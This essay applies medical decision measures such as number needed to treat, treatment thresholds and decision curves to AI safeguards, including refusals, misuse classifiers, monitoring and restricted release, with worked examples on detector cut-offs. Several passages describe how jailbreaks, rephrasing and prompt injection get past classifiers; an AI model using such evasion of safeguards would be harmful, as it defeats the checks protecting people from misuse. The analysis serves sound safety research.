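# Weighing AI safeguards by absolute benefit and absolute harm: when a refusal, monitor or restriction is worth its cost

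## Absolute risk, number needed to treat and the treatment threshold

An AI safeguard is any measure a company takes to reduce harm from an AI system. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, train the models to refuse certain requests, screen conversations for misuse and withhold some abilities from the general public. Most of the harms they hope to prevent, such as a serious cyberattack or an attempt to make a biological weapon, are rare relative to the number of conversations. The same measures also hinder people doing ordinary work, such as a security engineer probing her own employer's network or a biologist whose question about a virus resembles a dangerous one. A safeguard that works can therefore do more harm than good if the danger was small to begin with and the burden on everyone else is large.

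Doctors face a similar choice when they prescribe a preventive drug. Many of the people who take it would never have fallen ill, but all of them risk its side effects. Medical researchers have developed a few measures for this choice, and a formula for the level of risk above which treatment does more good than harm. No AI company appears to publish such measures for its safeguards, so any such calculation for AI has to start from assumed numbers.

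### Relative and absolute reductions

The PROSEVA trial, reported in *Prone Positioning in Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Guérin, Richard and colleagues, 2013), is a clear medical example. It tested a simple treatment for patients with severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which the lungs take up too little oxygen and the patient depends on a ventilator. Doctors in 27 intensive care units randomly assigned 237 patients to lie on their stomachs for at least 16 hours at a time and 229 to stay on their backs. Within 28 days, 32.8% of the patients left on their backs had died, compared with 16.0% of those turned onto their stomachs.

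The 32.8% is the baseline risk, meaning how often the harm occurs without the treatment. The other measures follow from it:

- Absolute risk reduction (ARR) = baseline risk − risk with treatment = 32.8% − 16.0% = 16.8 percentage points
- Relative risk reduction (RRR) = ARR / baseline risk = 16.8 / 32.8 = about 51%
- Number needed to treat (NNT) = 1 / ARR = 1 / 0.168 = about 6

An NNT of 6 means that doctors must turn six patients for one more to be alive after 28 days. Of those six, roughly four would have lived anyway and one dies despite being turned.

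The trial's percentages and group sizes give a 95% confidence interval for the ARR of about 9 to 24 points, which corresponds to an NNT between 4 and 11. The patients on their backs were also somewhat sicker at the start, which may have made the treatment look more effective than it was. An NNT also applies only to a particular comparison over a particular time, as ClinCalc's *Number Needed to Treat*, an online calculator for clinicians, notes. By day 90 of PROSEVA, 41.0% of the patients on their backs had died, compared with 23.6% of those treated face down. The relative reduction had fallen to 42%, but the absolute reduction had risen slightly, to 17.4 points.

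If the same 51% relative reduction applies to a harm that strikes one person in 10,000, the risk falls to about half that, the ARR is roughly 0.005 percentage points, and the NNT is about 19,500. bpac NZ, which publishes guidance for doctors in New Zealand, gives the similar example of a drug that lowers a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is a relative reduction of 50% and an NNT of 10,000.

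Real treatments show the same spread. Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, looked at drugs for high blood pressure, which cut strokes by 40% in patients with either moderate or mild hypertension. In the moderate group, the drugs lowered the five-year risk of stroke from about 20% to 12%, so the NNT is 13. In the mild group, the risk without the drugs was only 1.5%, so the NNT is 167. Cook and Sackett also show how to estimate the NNT for other patients. If a patient's baseline risk is *f* times that of the trial's patients and the relative reduction is the same, the patient's NNT is the trial's NNT divided by *f*, so half the baseline risk gives twice the NNT.

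A claim that a safeguard cuts some kind of misuse by half, or by 95%, is not enough to judge its worth without the baseline rate. This matters because relative figures are persuasive. *Introducing Medicine by the Numbers* (Siwek and Newman, 2015) notes that patients and physicians tend to respond more strongly to the relative reduction, although it tends to overstate the benefit.

The number needed to harm (NNH) applies the same arithmetic to side effects. It is how many people must receive a treatment for one of them to suffer a given side effect, or 1 divided by the extra risk of that side effect. PROSEVA is of little use as an example because complications were about equally common in both groups, except for cardiac arrests, which were more common in patients on their backs. Suppose instead that a drug causes a rash in an extra 2% of the people who take it. Its NNH is 50, and if its NNT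 is 100, it causes two rashes for every illness it prevents.

For an AI safeguard, the same ratio is the number of legitimate sessions blocked for each harm prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in a million would lead to some harm if the company did nothing, and that a safeguard prevents 90% of those cases. The ARR is 9 in ten million, and the NNT is about 1.1 million sessions. If the safeguard also wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate sessions, an NNH of 50, the company blocks about 22,000 legitimate sessions for each harm it prevents. Blocking that many would be clearly excessive to stop one forged invoice but well worth it to stop a mass poisoning, and neither the NNT nor the NNH shows which case applies. Siwek and Newman likewise call the choice of a favourable threshold in medicine a judgment call.

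### The treatment threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned that judgment into a formula. Their doctor does not know whether the patient has the disease, has no further test to order, and must either treat or not. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a value, or utility. In the notation of Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*:

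- U1: the patient has the disease and gets the treatment
- U2: the patient is healthy and gets the treatment
- U3: the patient has the disease and goes untreated
- U4: the patient is healthy and goes untreated

Let *p* be the probability of disease. Treating has an expected value of *p*·U1 + (1 − *p*)·U2, and not treating has an expected value of *p*·U3 + (1 − *p*)·U4. Write B for the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, U1 − U3, and H for the harm of treating someone who does not, U4 − U2. Side effects in people who do have the disease are already inside B, which is a net figure. Treating is then the better choice when

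*p*·B > (1 − *p*)·H, that is, when *p* > H / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the benefit to a sick patient is nine times the harm to a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. If the benefit is 999 times the harm, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so a doctor can use the formula without putting either on an absolute scale. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a lower testing threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, for cases where a test is available.

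The treatment threshold can be adapted to AI safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that a request comes from someone who means harm, B the benefit of blocking that person, and H the harm of blocking a legitimate user. The company should block the request whenever *p* exceeds H / (B + H). Weighing benefit against harm is harder here than in medicine because the blocked user and the protected victim are different people, whereas a patient receives both the benefit and the harm of a treatment.

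A second difficulty lies in what counts as the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that doctors often misapply the classic formula to prevention. A patient who has had one blood clot may take anticoagulants to avoid another. If the doctor treats the next clot as the disease and also as the bad outcome, the clot enters the calculation twice, once as a probability and once as a utility. Their remedy is to take the underlying condition as certain and to ask how high the risk of the *outcome* must be. That threshold is simpler:

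minimum outcome risk = harm of treatment / RRR.

Both versions apply to AI. A company deciding on a single request is like the diagnosing doctor, because it does not know whether the user is malicious. A company deciding whether to apply a safeguard to every user is like the doctor who prescribes prevention, and needs to know how often the harm would occur.

Malicious requests also often don't lead to harm, and Djulbegovic and colleagues' fuller formula accounts for this. The probability threshold equals the value-weighted harm of treatment divided by RRR × M, where M is the chance that an untreated patient with the disease goes on to suffer the outcome. Suppose that blocking a request is one ten-millionth as bad as the harm it is meant to prevent, and that a block cuts the chance of that harm by 90%. If every malicious request would end in harm, the company should block at any probability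 of malice above about 1 in 9 million. If only one in a thousand would, the threshold rises to about 1 in 9,000. In that case, assuming that every malicious request would end in harm sets the threshold a thousand times too low.

### The threshold NNT and the minimum event rate

A doctor with trial results in hand usually has an NNT and a list of side effects, and no utilities. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001), in *When should an effective treatment be used?*, recast the threshold in those terms. Give each side effect a relative value: how bad it is compared with the event the treatment prevents. Multiply each side effect's rate by its relative value and add up the products. Then

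threshold NNT = 1 / (rate₁ × value₁ + rate₂ × value₂ + …).

At this NNT the benefits of treating that many patients exactly equal the harms. A treatment is worth giving when its actual NNT is lower. The baseline risk at which this happens, which Sinclair and colleagues call the minimum event rate, is

minimum event rate = 1 / (threshold NNT × RRR).

Suppose the blood pressure drugs cause an injurious fall in 2% of patients over five years, a figure invented for this example, and that patients consider such a fall half as bad as a stroke. The threshold NNT is then 1 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 100. With the RRR of 40%, the minimum event rate is 1 / (100 × 0.4) = 2.5%. Patients with moderate hypertension easily meet both thresholds, with a baseline risk of 20% and an NNT of 13. Patients with mild hypertension meet neither, with a baseline risk of 1.5% and an NNT of 167, even though the drugs reduce their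 risk of stroke by the same 40%.

Mild, common side effects count too. If the drugs also make 20% of patients dizzy, and dizziness is one hundredth as bad as a stroke, the sum rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the threshold NNT drops to about 83, and the minimum event rate rises to 3%.

Some treatments burden everyone who receives them, if only because having to take a pill is itself a harm. Marcucci and Sinclair (2013), in *A generalised model for individualising a treatment recommendation based on group-level evidence*, treat the rate of this harm as 100%. The ARR needed to justify the treatment then equals how bad the burden is relative to the event the treatment prevents. A rule under which a company stores every user's conversations for safety checks also burdens everyone. If users thought the storage one millionth as bad as the harm it was meant to prevent, it would have to prevent at least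 one such harm for every million users.

### Why the same safeguard can be right for one group and wrong for another

The minimum event rate implies a picture that Glasziou and Irwig (1995), in *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment*, draw as two lines on a graph, building on earlier work by Lubsen and Tijssen. Baseline risk runs along the bottom. The benefit line climbs steadily, because a constant relative reduction prevents more events where there are more to prevent. The harm line stays flat, because a drug's side effects do not depend on how much the patient needed it. In symbols,

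net benefit = risk × RRR − harm.

Somewhere on the left the lines cross, and patients below that point are better off without the treatment.

Glasziou and Irwig's example is warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but occasionally causes fatal bleeding in the brain. The relative reduction in strokes was about 73%. To compare strokes with deaths, they used estimates that life after a stroke keeps 0.7 to 0.8 of its normal quality, which makes one death about as bad as four strokes. On those figures, the benefit equals the harm at a stroke risk of between 2% and 3% a year. In one of the trials, about 26% of participants had no risk factors, either clinical or on a heart scan, and their stroke risk was below that level. Although the trial's result was strongly positive, Glasziou and Irwig conclude that these participants stood to gain nothing from the drug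 on balance.

Baseline risk can vary widely within one such group. Marcucci and Sinclair cite an analysis of a statin trial in which the predicted risk of heart attacks and similar events varied about twentyfold among participants. The relative reduction was 44%, and the predicted ARR over ten years ranged from about 1% to 20%, so the NNT ranged from 100 to 5.

The burden of false positives, the legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts, stays roughly constant as the baseline risk falls, while the benefit shrinks towards zero. A safeguard that wrongly stops 2% of legitimate sessions does so whether one user in a thousand means harm or one in ten million. A company therefore has reason to consider the baseline separately for each type of request and each group of users, because the average risk can be above the level at which benefit equals burden even when the risk for most of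 the traffic is below it.

Before relying on the graph, Glasziou and Irwig insist on checking that the relative reduction is constant across levels of risk and that the harm is independent of risk. Both assumptions held for warfarin. The first did not hold for a class of heart-rhythm drugs given after a heart attack, which raised mortality among low-risk patients and lowered it only among high-risk patients. The first assumption seems especially doubtful for AI because attackers, unlike blood clots, can adapt to what is used against them. A determined attacker will rephrase a request until a version gets through, so a safeguard may stop most casual misuse but rather little of the misuse that matters most.

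### The kinds of safeguard

Anthropic, an American AI company, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to all customers and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has some of these lifted and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic kept this division in version 5.2, released that November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

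Refusal is the oldest kind of safeguard. Developers train the model itself to turn down harmful requests, and attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards. A legitimate user whose request is mistakenly refused gets no answer.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that flag potentially harmful requests or answers and can stop the main model from responding. A company can pair them with a fallback, which hands the flagged request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send requests that trigger the cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and those that trigger the biology safeguards to Claude Opus 5. When a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, the user then gets a weaker answer instead of none.

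Monitoring works later, on conversations that are under way or already over. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among its tools. Anthropic requires by default that it can keep Fable conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring. Most users lose no answers to monitoring, but every user whose conversations the company keeps loses some privacy. That loss is the clearest case of a burden with a rate of 100%.

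Restricted release limits who can use a capability. It usually takes the form of trusted access, where a company gives verified users a model with looser safeguards. Mythos is an example. The downside is that legitimate users go without this access if they cannot get verified or give up on applying.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, similarly sorts measures against malicious users into robustness (refusals that withstand jailbreaks), usage monitoring and trust-based access. OpenAI has been rewriting the document since the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

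Developers generally stack these measures so that one catches what another misses, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls defence in depth. Each layer's baseline risk is therefore whatever risk remains after the earlier layers. Suppose that ten sessions in a million would lead to harm, that refusals prevent 90% of those cases and that a classifier then prevents 90% of the rest. Both layers have the same relative reduction, but the refusals have an NNT of about 111,000 sessions and the classifier one of about 1.1 million. The classifier may well inconvenience as many legitimate users as it would on its own. Anyone who quotes an NNT for a safeguard therefore has to state which other safeguards were already running.

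The medical terms carry over to AI as follows.

| In medicine | For an AI safeguard |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Refusal, classifier, monitoring or restricted release |
| Patient | User, session or request |
| Disease | Malicious intent behind a request |
| Event that the treatment prevents | Harm that the user would cause with the model's help |
| Side effect | Blocked or weaker answer for a legitimate user, or loss of privacy |
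| Baseline risk | How often the harm would occur without the safeguard, per session, user or year |
| NNT | Sessions or users under the safeguard for each harm it prevents |
| NNH | Sessions or users under the safeguard for each false positive or other side effect |
| Treatment threshold | Probability of malice or harm above which intervening does more good than harm |

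## The case for intervening only where expected benefit exceeds expected cost

The treatment threshold implies that a company should keep tightening an AI safeguard as long as each further step prevents more harm than it causes, and then stop. On this view, a safeguard is like a drug that everyone has to take, so the total burden on legitimate users counts, even if the burden on each of them is small.

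The best argument for the rule works without putting a dollar value on any harm or benefit. Suppose a company tries to prevent equally serious frauds in two products. In the first, stopping one more fraud would mean blocking another 1,000 legitimate requests. In the second, the company blocks 100,000 to stop the last fraud it catches. If it loosened the second safeguard enough to let one more fraud through, and tightened the first enough to stop two more, it would prevent more fraud and block about 98,000 fewer legitimate requests. The company can find this improvement only by comparing the two safeguards.

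The rule allows even a very strict safeguard if the harm is grave enough. Some of the burdens a safeguard imposes also reduce safety. If it blocks a security engineer who is looking for a flaw, an attacker may find the flaw first. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm" in some requests. It resolves the conflict by having the model follow instructions unless they fall into a category that calls for refusal or a safer answer. Weighing expected benefit against expected cost is one way to set the boundaries of such categories.

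### A worked example

In this invented example, one session in a million is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious sessions but wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. In a million sessions, it blocks about 10,000 legitimate sessions and, on average, 0.95 malicious ones, or roughly 10,500 legitimate sessions for each malicious one.

If one malicious session in 1,000 would have led to harm, the company blocks about 10.5 million legitimate sessions for each harm it prevents. If each block costs a legitimate user $1, the safeguard pays only if the harm is worse than a loss of about $10.5 million. In the medical terms, the NNH is 100 sessions and the NNT is a little over a billion. The general formula is

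blocks per harm prevented = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate / (*p* × recall × *M*),

where *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious and *M* is the share of malicious sessions that would lead to harm, as in the formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues.

Some inputs affect the break-even harm much more than others. Changing one input at a time, it would fall from $10.5 million to about $105,000 if one session in 10,000 were malicious, to about $1 million if false positives were cut from 1% to 0.1%, and to $10 million if recall improved from 95% to 100%. Once a classifier catches most malicious sessions, reducing false positives can lower the break-even harm far more than improving recall.

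A recall of 95% at a false positive rate of 1% is also an optimistic assumption for some tasks. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads to redirect it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best detector was Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question with a probability. It caught 12.5% of the attacks, and the weakest detector caught 0.9%. With Jev's recall in the example above, the company would block 80,000 legitimate sessions for each malicious one, so a malicious session would have to cause more than $80 million in harm to justify the blocking. With the weakest detector's recall, the threshold would be $1.1 billion. Lan and colleagues deliberately included disguised and unfamiliar attacks, so the detectors might do better on ordinary ones.

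Screening also adds a small delay and computing expense to every request, blocked or not. In tests from *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), one setup that used a large model as a filter took almost a second per request, compared with about a quarter of a second for a dedicated moderation service. If each check in the worked example cost a tenth of a cent in computing and delay, the break-even harm would rise from $10.5 million to about $11.6 million.

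### Choosing the cut-off

Most classifiers give each request a score, and the company chooses the cut-off above which it blocks requests. Lowering the cut-off catches more malicious requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, with one point for each possible cut-off. It usually rises steeply at first, as the classifier catches the obvious cases, and then flattens.

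Let B again be the benefit of blocking a malicious request and H the harm of blocking a legitimate one. Compared with no safeguard, the value per request is

*p* × recall × B − (1 − *p*) × false positive rate × H.

Lowering the cut-off a little is worthwhile as long as the first term grows by more than the second. The best cut-off is therefore the point where the slope of the curve equals

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (H / B).

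Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) state the same condition in *Decision curve analysis revisited* using the treatment threshold, whose odds are H / B. As malicious requests become rarer, the slope has to be steeper and the company should block fewer requests.

Suppose the harm in the worked example is worth $100 million. Stopping a malicious session is then worth $100,000, because only one in 1,000 would have led to harm. The required slope is 10, meaning each extra percentage point of false positives has to bring at least ten points of recall. Suppose also that a looser cut-off would catch 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly block only 0.2% of legitimate ones. Per million sessions, the strict cut-off brings $95,000 of benefit at a cost of $10,000, and the looser one brings $90,000 at a cost of $2,000. The looser cut-off is better by $3,000, even though the strict one easily passes the break-even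 test.

Developers often choose cut-offs without considering how much harm each kind of error does. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two methods on a sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The first maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. On a smooth ROC curve, this picks the point where the slope is 1. That point is right only if B / H, the benefit of stopping a malicious request divided by the harm of blocking a harmless one, equals (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is the share of requests that are malicious. Choosing it therefore implies that stopping a malicious request is worth one false block if half of all requests are malicious, and about a million false blocks if one in a million is. The second method sets the cut-off at the lowest score of any harmful text in the sample, which catches all of them regardless of how many harmless texts are blocked.

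Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold for flagging content. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that reasons in words before giving a verdict. The guard's scores were almost exactly zero or one in 99.8% of cases, so there were very few intermediate scores to set a threshold between. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

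### Decision curves

Doctors and patients disagree about how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary treatment. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) offers a way to compare tests without settling that disagreement. For each treatment threshold that a reasonable person might hold, the analyst calculates

net benefit = recall × *p* − false positive rate × (1 − *p*) × *w*,

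where *w* is the odds at the threshold, or H / B. The decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a hypothetical study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. One in ten has a dangerous tumour. A second test catches 40% of these tumours and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one dangerous tumour has a threshold of 10%, so *w* is 1/9. The net benefit of using the second test is then 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which is as good as finding three tumours per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of zero. For a doctor with a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is about 0.035 with the test and about 0.053 with a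 biopsy for everyone, so this doctor should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

Comparing a safeguard with blocking everything and blocking nothing is useful because an elaborate system can do worse than either. Lan and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to a false block, 100 to a missed attack and 0.5 to having a larger model review an input, and they call these weights illustrative. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the three detectors they paired with a reviewer had to send it more than nine inputs in ten, and the average cost was between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have cost 0.12 per input, because 88% of the inputs were attacks. In a service where one input in 1,000 is an attack, allowing everything would cost 0.10 per input, less than reviewing a quarter of the inputs would.

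### Why each tightening step needs its own NNT

Averages can be misleading, as a well-known calculation about cancer screening shows. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, retells a 1975 study by Neuhauser and Lewicki of a test for blood in the stool, which the American Cancer Society recommended at the time doing six times. Each test finds 11 of every 12 colon cancers still undetected. Among 10,000 people with 72 cancers, six rounds cost $175,749, or $2,441 per cancer found, which looks like good value. But the first test finds 66 of the cancers and the sixth finds 0.0003, at a cost of about $47 million per cancer.

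In *The sixth stool guaiac test*, Brown and Burrows (1990) later disputed the $47 million figure, which does depend on each test being independent of the others. If the tests tend to miss the same tumours every time, the later ones find different numbers of cancers than the calculation assumes. The average would still be the wrong figure for deciding whether to do a sixth test.

The same thing can happen when a company lowers a classifier's cut-off. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put the filter Jev in front of a small language model and tested different cut-offs on 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. Without the filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the safe ones. With a cut-off of 0.50, it answered only 2.4% of the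 harmful prompts, but 10.8% of the safe ones got no answer.

The last three columns of the table show how many legitimate requests each step blocks for every malicious request it stops, depending on how common malicious requests are. Cognetti and Krishnamachari do not calculate this ratio at realistic base rates, but it can be calculated from their results.

| Change in cut-off | Fewer harmful prompts answered (of 720) | More safe prompts refused (of 250) | 1 in 100 malicious | 1 in 1,000 malicious | 1 in a million malicious |
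|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter to 0.90 | 480 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 6,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.765 | 14 | 6 | 122 | 1,233 | 1.2 million |
| 0.765 to 0.51 | 16 | 15 | 267 | 2,697 | 2.7 million |
| 0.51 to 0.50 | 0 | 2 | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| Whole change, no filter to 0.50 | 510 | 24 | 13 | 135 | 136,000 |

The first step accounts for 480 of the 510 answers prevented and only one of the 24 extra refusals. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, the filter at 0.50 has an NNT of about 1,400 requests per malicious answer prevented. The step from 0.90 to 0.765 has an NNT of about 51,000, and the step from 0.51 to 0.50 prevents nothing. Someone who saw only the overall figure of 135 blocks per malicious answer prevented could not tell that the later steps require far more blocks per answer prevented.

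The table also shows which cut-off to choose. At a base rate of 1 malicious request in 1,000, a company should use the filter at 0.90 if preventing one malicious answer is worth more than 6 false blocks. It should lower the cut-off to 0.765 only if preventing one is worth more than 1,233 false blocks, and to 0.51 only if it is worth more than 2,697. A decision curve gives the same result in another form. The next table shows the net benefit compared with no filter at the same base rate, measured in malicious answers prevented per 100,000 requests.

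| Cut-off | One prevented answer is worth 100 false blocks | Worth 1,000 | Worth 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.6 |
| 0.765 | 40.6 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| 0.51 | −17.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| 0.50 | −25.1 | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Block everything | −914 | −25.5 | 53.5 |

At the lowest valuation, the two strictest cut-offs are worse than no filter, while at the highest, 0.51 is the best option. If only one request in a million is malicious, the same pattern appears at valuations about a thousand times higher.

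These numbers are rough. The first step rests on one blocked prompt out of 250 safe ones, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from almost zero to 2.2%, so the 6 in the first table could be as high as 33. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari picked a cut-off that kept refusals of safe prompts within 10% on part of the data, the rate on the rest was 14%. In a sample of 40 answers to harmful prompts, six were harmless, so some of the prevented answers would have done no damage. The safe prompts are much harder to classify than ordinary requests, which probably inflates the number of false blocks. If only one legitimate request in 100 were this tricky and the filter never blocked the rest, the number of false blocks per malicious answer prevented would fall a hundredfold.

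How likely a blocked request is to be malicious depends partly on how common malicious requests are, so neither a classifier's score nor its benchmark results are enough to determine it. Of the 662 prompts that Jev scored at 0.90 or above, 661 were harmful, but almost three quarters of all the prompts in the study were harmful. With the same error rates, about 19% of blocked requests would be malicious if one request in 1,000 were malicious, and about one in 4,400 would be if one in a million were. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting this share, called precision, for a plausible range of base rates, and separately for different kinds of request where their base rates differ.

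The same cut-off score can also catch a larger share of some kinds of attack than of others. At 0.50, Jev caught 97% of the harmful prompts in this study but only 35% of the prompt injections in Lan and colleagues' test. A company therefore has to measure the curve on its own traffic before it can find the right point.

### A therapeutic index for AI safety

Failure-First, a group that tests AI systems for failures and sells related services, has proposed a single number for comparing a safeguard's benefit with its harm. It borrows the idea from pharmacology, where the therapeutic index compares the dose of a drug that is toxic to half of patients with the dose that works for half of them. The AI version divides the safeguard's benefit by the harm it does, and measures both where the AI could cause harm. For a robot, that means measuring how it moves rather than what it writes. A value below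 1 means the safeguard does more harm than good.

Safeguards can fail or do harm in five ways. They can directly make behaviour worse, create false confidence, lose their effect in long contexts, reveal weaknesses to attackers through published tests, or produce cautious wording that hides a dangerous action. Evidence for the first comes from *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents in 16 languages. According to Failure-First, the safety intervention in that study greatly reduced harmful outcomes in English but increased them in Japanese.

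Failure-First puts the index far above 1 for safety training in an ordinary chatbot, and between 0.3 and 1.5 for the same training in a robot that works near people. For certifying robots through adversarial testing, it estimates 0.2 to 0.8, assuming a certificate discourages spending on physical protections such as limits on force. It also suggests that regulators could waive special monitoring when the index is 5 or above and forbid deployment in robots when it is below 1. But it describes all these values as illustrative, and says that nobody can yet calculate the index rigorously or has evaluated a safeguard with it.

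Even with good data, the index would be a poor guide to how strict a safeguard should be. None of the five costs covers legitimate users who get no answer, so a chatbot that refused half of all harmless requests could still score very well. Adding that cost would not be enough, because ranking by ratio tends to put small, cheap measures first. In the worked example with a harm of $100 million, the benefit is 9.5 times the cost at the strict cut-off and 45 times the cost at the looser one. If the harm were twice as bad, the strict cut-off would become the better choice by $2,000 per million sessions, but the looser one would still have a much higher ratio. Subtracting cost from benefit identifies the better cut-off in both cases.

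### When the inputs are unknown

An obvious objection is that companies do not know these inputs. Nobody has a reliable count of malicious sessions, let alone of those that would have ended in harm, and people disagree about how to weigh blocking a biologist's legitimate work against preventing a poisoning. Putting guesses into a formula may only make the result look more rigorous than it is.

The usual reply is that a company cannot avoid assuming values for the inputs. Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody can use a predicted risk to make a decision without some idea of what counts as high. Choosing a cut-off settles what counts as high, and the values behind that choice can be calculated from it. Suppose a company runs the Jev filter at 0.51 instead of 0.765, and one request in a million is malicious. For that choice to be right, preventing one malicious answer must be worth at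 least 2.7 million false blocks. If one malicious answer in 1,000 leads to harm, preventing one harm must be worth at least 2.7 billion false blocks. That might be reasonable if the harm is a pandemic, but hardly if it is a stolen password.

Refusing to weigh benefit against cost does not avoid the trade-off. *SafeHarbor* (2026) presents a safeguard for AI agents that follows what the paper calls a zero-tolerance principle. Its strict cut-offs keep the leakage of harmful requests below 0.5%, but only about a quarter of benign requests then take the fast route through the system. Taken literally, zero tolerance would justify any amount of delay to stop one more harmful request. The safeguard still lets some harmful requests through, so in practice its design limits how much delay is acceptable.

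A company can also use partial knowledge. It can estimate how common each type of request is, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does with a public collection of chatbot conversations, even if the resulting harm is much harder to estimate. Where the base rate is uncertain, Rousson and Zumbrunn suggest drawing decision curves for a range of plausible values. Sometimes the choice barely depends on the unknowns. In the Jev study, a cut-off of 0.51 is better than 0.50 at every base rate, because it blocks fewer safe prompts and lets through no more harmful ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the cut-off of 0.90 is best if stopping one harmful prompt is worth anywhere from 6 to 1,233 false blocks, a range of about 200 to one. Testing more cut-offs would narrow that range, but a company could still choose well with a valuation that is wrong by a factor of ten.

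For the gravest harms, however, the uncertainty may be much larger than that. Working backwards from a cut-off shows what a company has assumed, but not whether the assumption is right. If the chance that a malicious session leads to a catastrophe could plausibly be as high as one in a thousand or as low as one in a billion, the break-even harm in the worked example ranges from $10.5 million to $10.5 trillion, and the same formula can justify either a strict safeguard or none.

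## The case for a wide safety margin when misuse could be catastrophic

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, knowing this would frustrate many legitimate users. The decision reflects the view that when misuse could be catastrophic, a company should block more than it believes is dangerous, and narrow the block as its classifiers improve.

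### Anthropic's reasons

Earlier Claude models also had biology classifiers, but these covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. At Fable's launch, Anthropic said it was no longer certain such narrow coverage was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

The evidence on how much Fable could help such a group was mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5 describes a trial in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus, using the model without its safeguards. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists, and the graders estimated that such plans would normally take about 72 working days. In a separate trial,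 five teams used the model to plan biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. It rated the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model".

Dangerous requests in biology can also look like ordinary research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Someone developing a weapon can therefore pose as a vaccine researcher.

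The third reason was speed. A classifier that could separate harmless biology from dangerous biology needed more work, and waiting for it would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. With a crude classifier, Anthropic could release the model to programmers, lawyers and other users straight away.

### How a safety margin works

A company could put a classifier's cut-off at the point where requests become ambiguous. A safety margin lowers the cut-off further, so the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this design for cybersecurity, where the margin for Fable was much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic counts penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system to find its weaknesses, as a high-risk use and aims to block it. The margin mostly contains lower-risk work, such as looking for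 flaws that other tools can already find.

The margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a harmful request by mistake, and it gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a perfect judge would score requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, with ambiguous requests starting at 50 and harmful ones at 70, and a jailbreak makes the classifier score every request 15 points too low.

| Request | True score | Score with jailbreak | Cut-off at 50, no margin | Cut-off at 30, with margin |
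|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably benign | 40 | 25 | Answered | Answered |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 45 | Answered | Blocked |
| Harmful | 80 | 65 | Blocked | Blocked |

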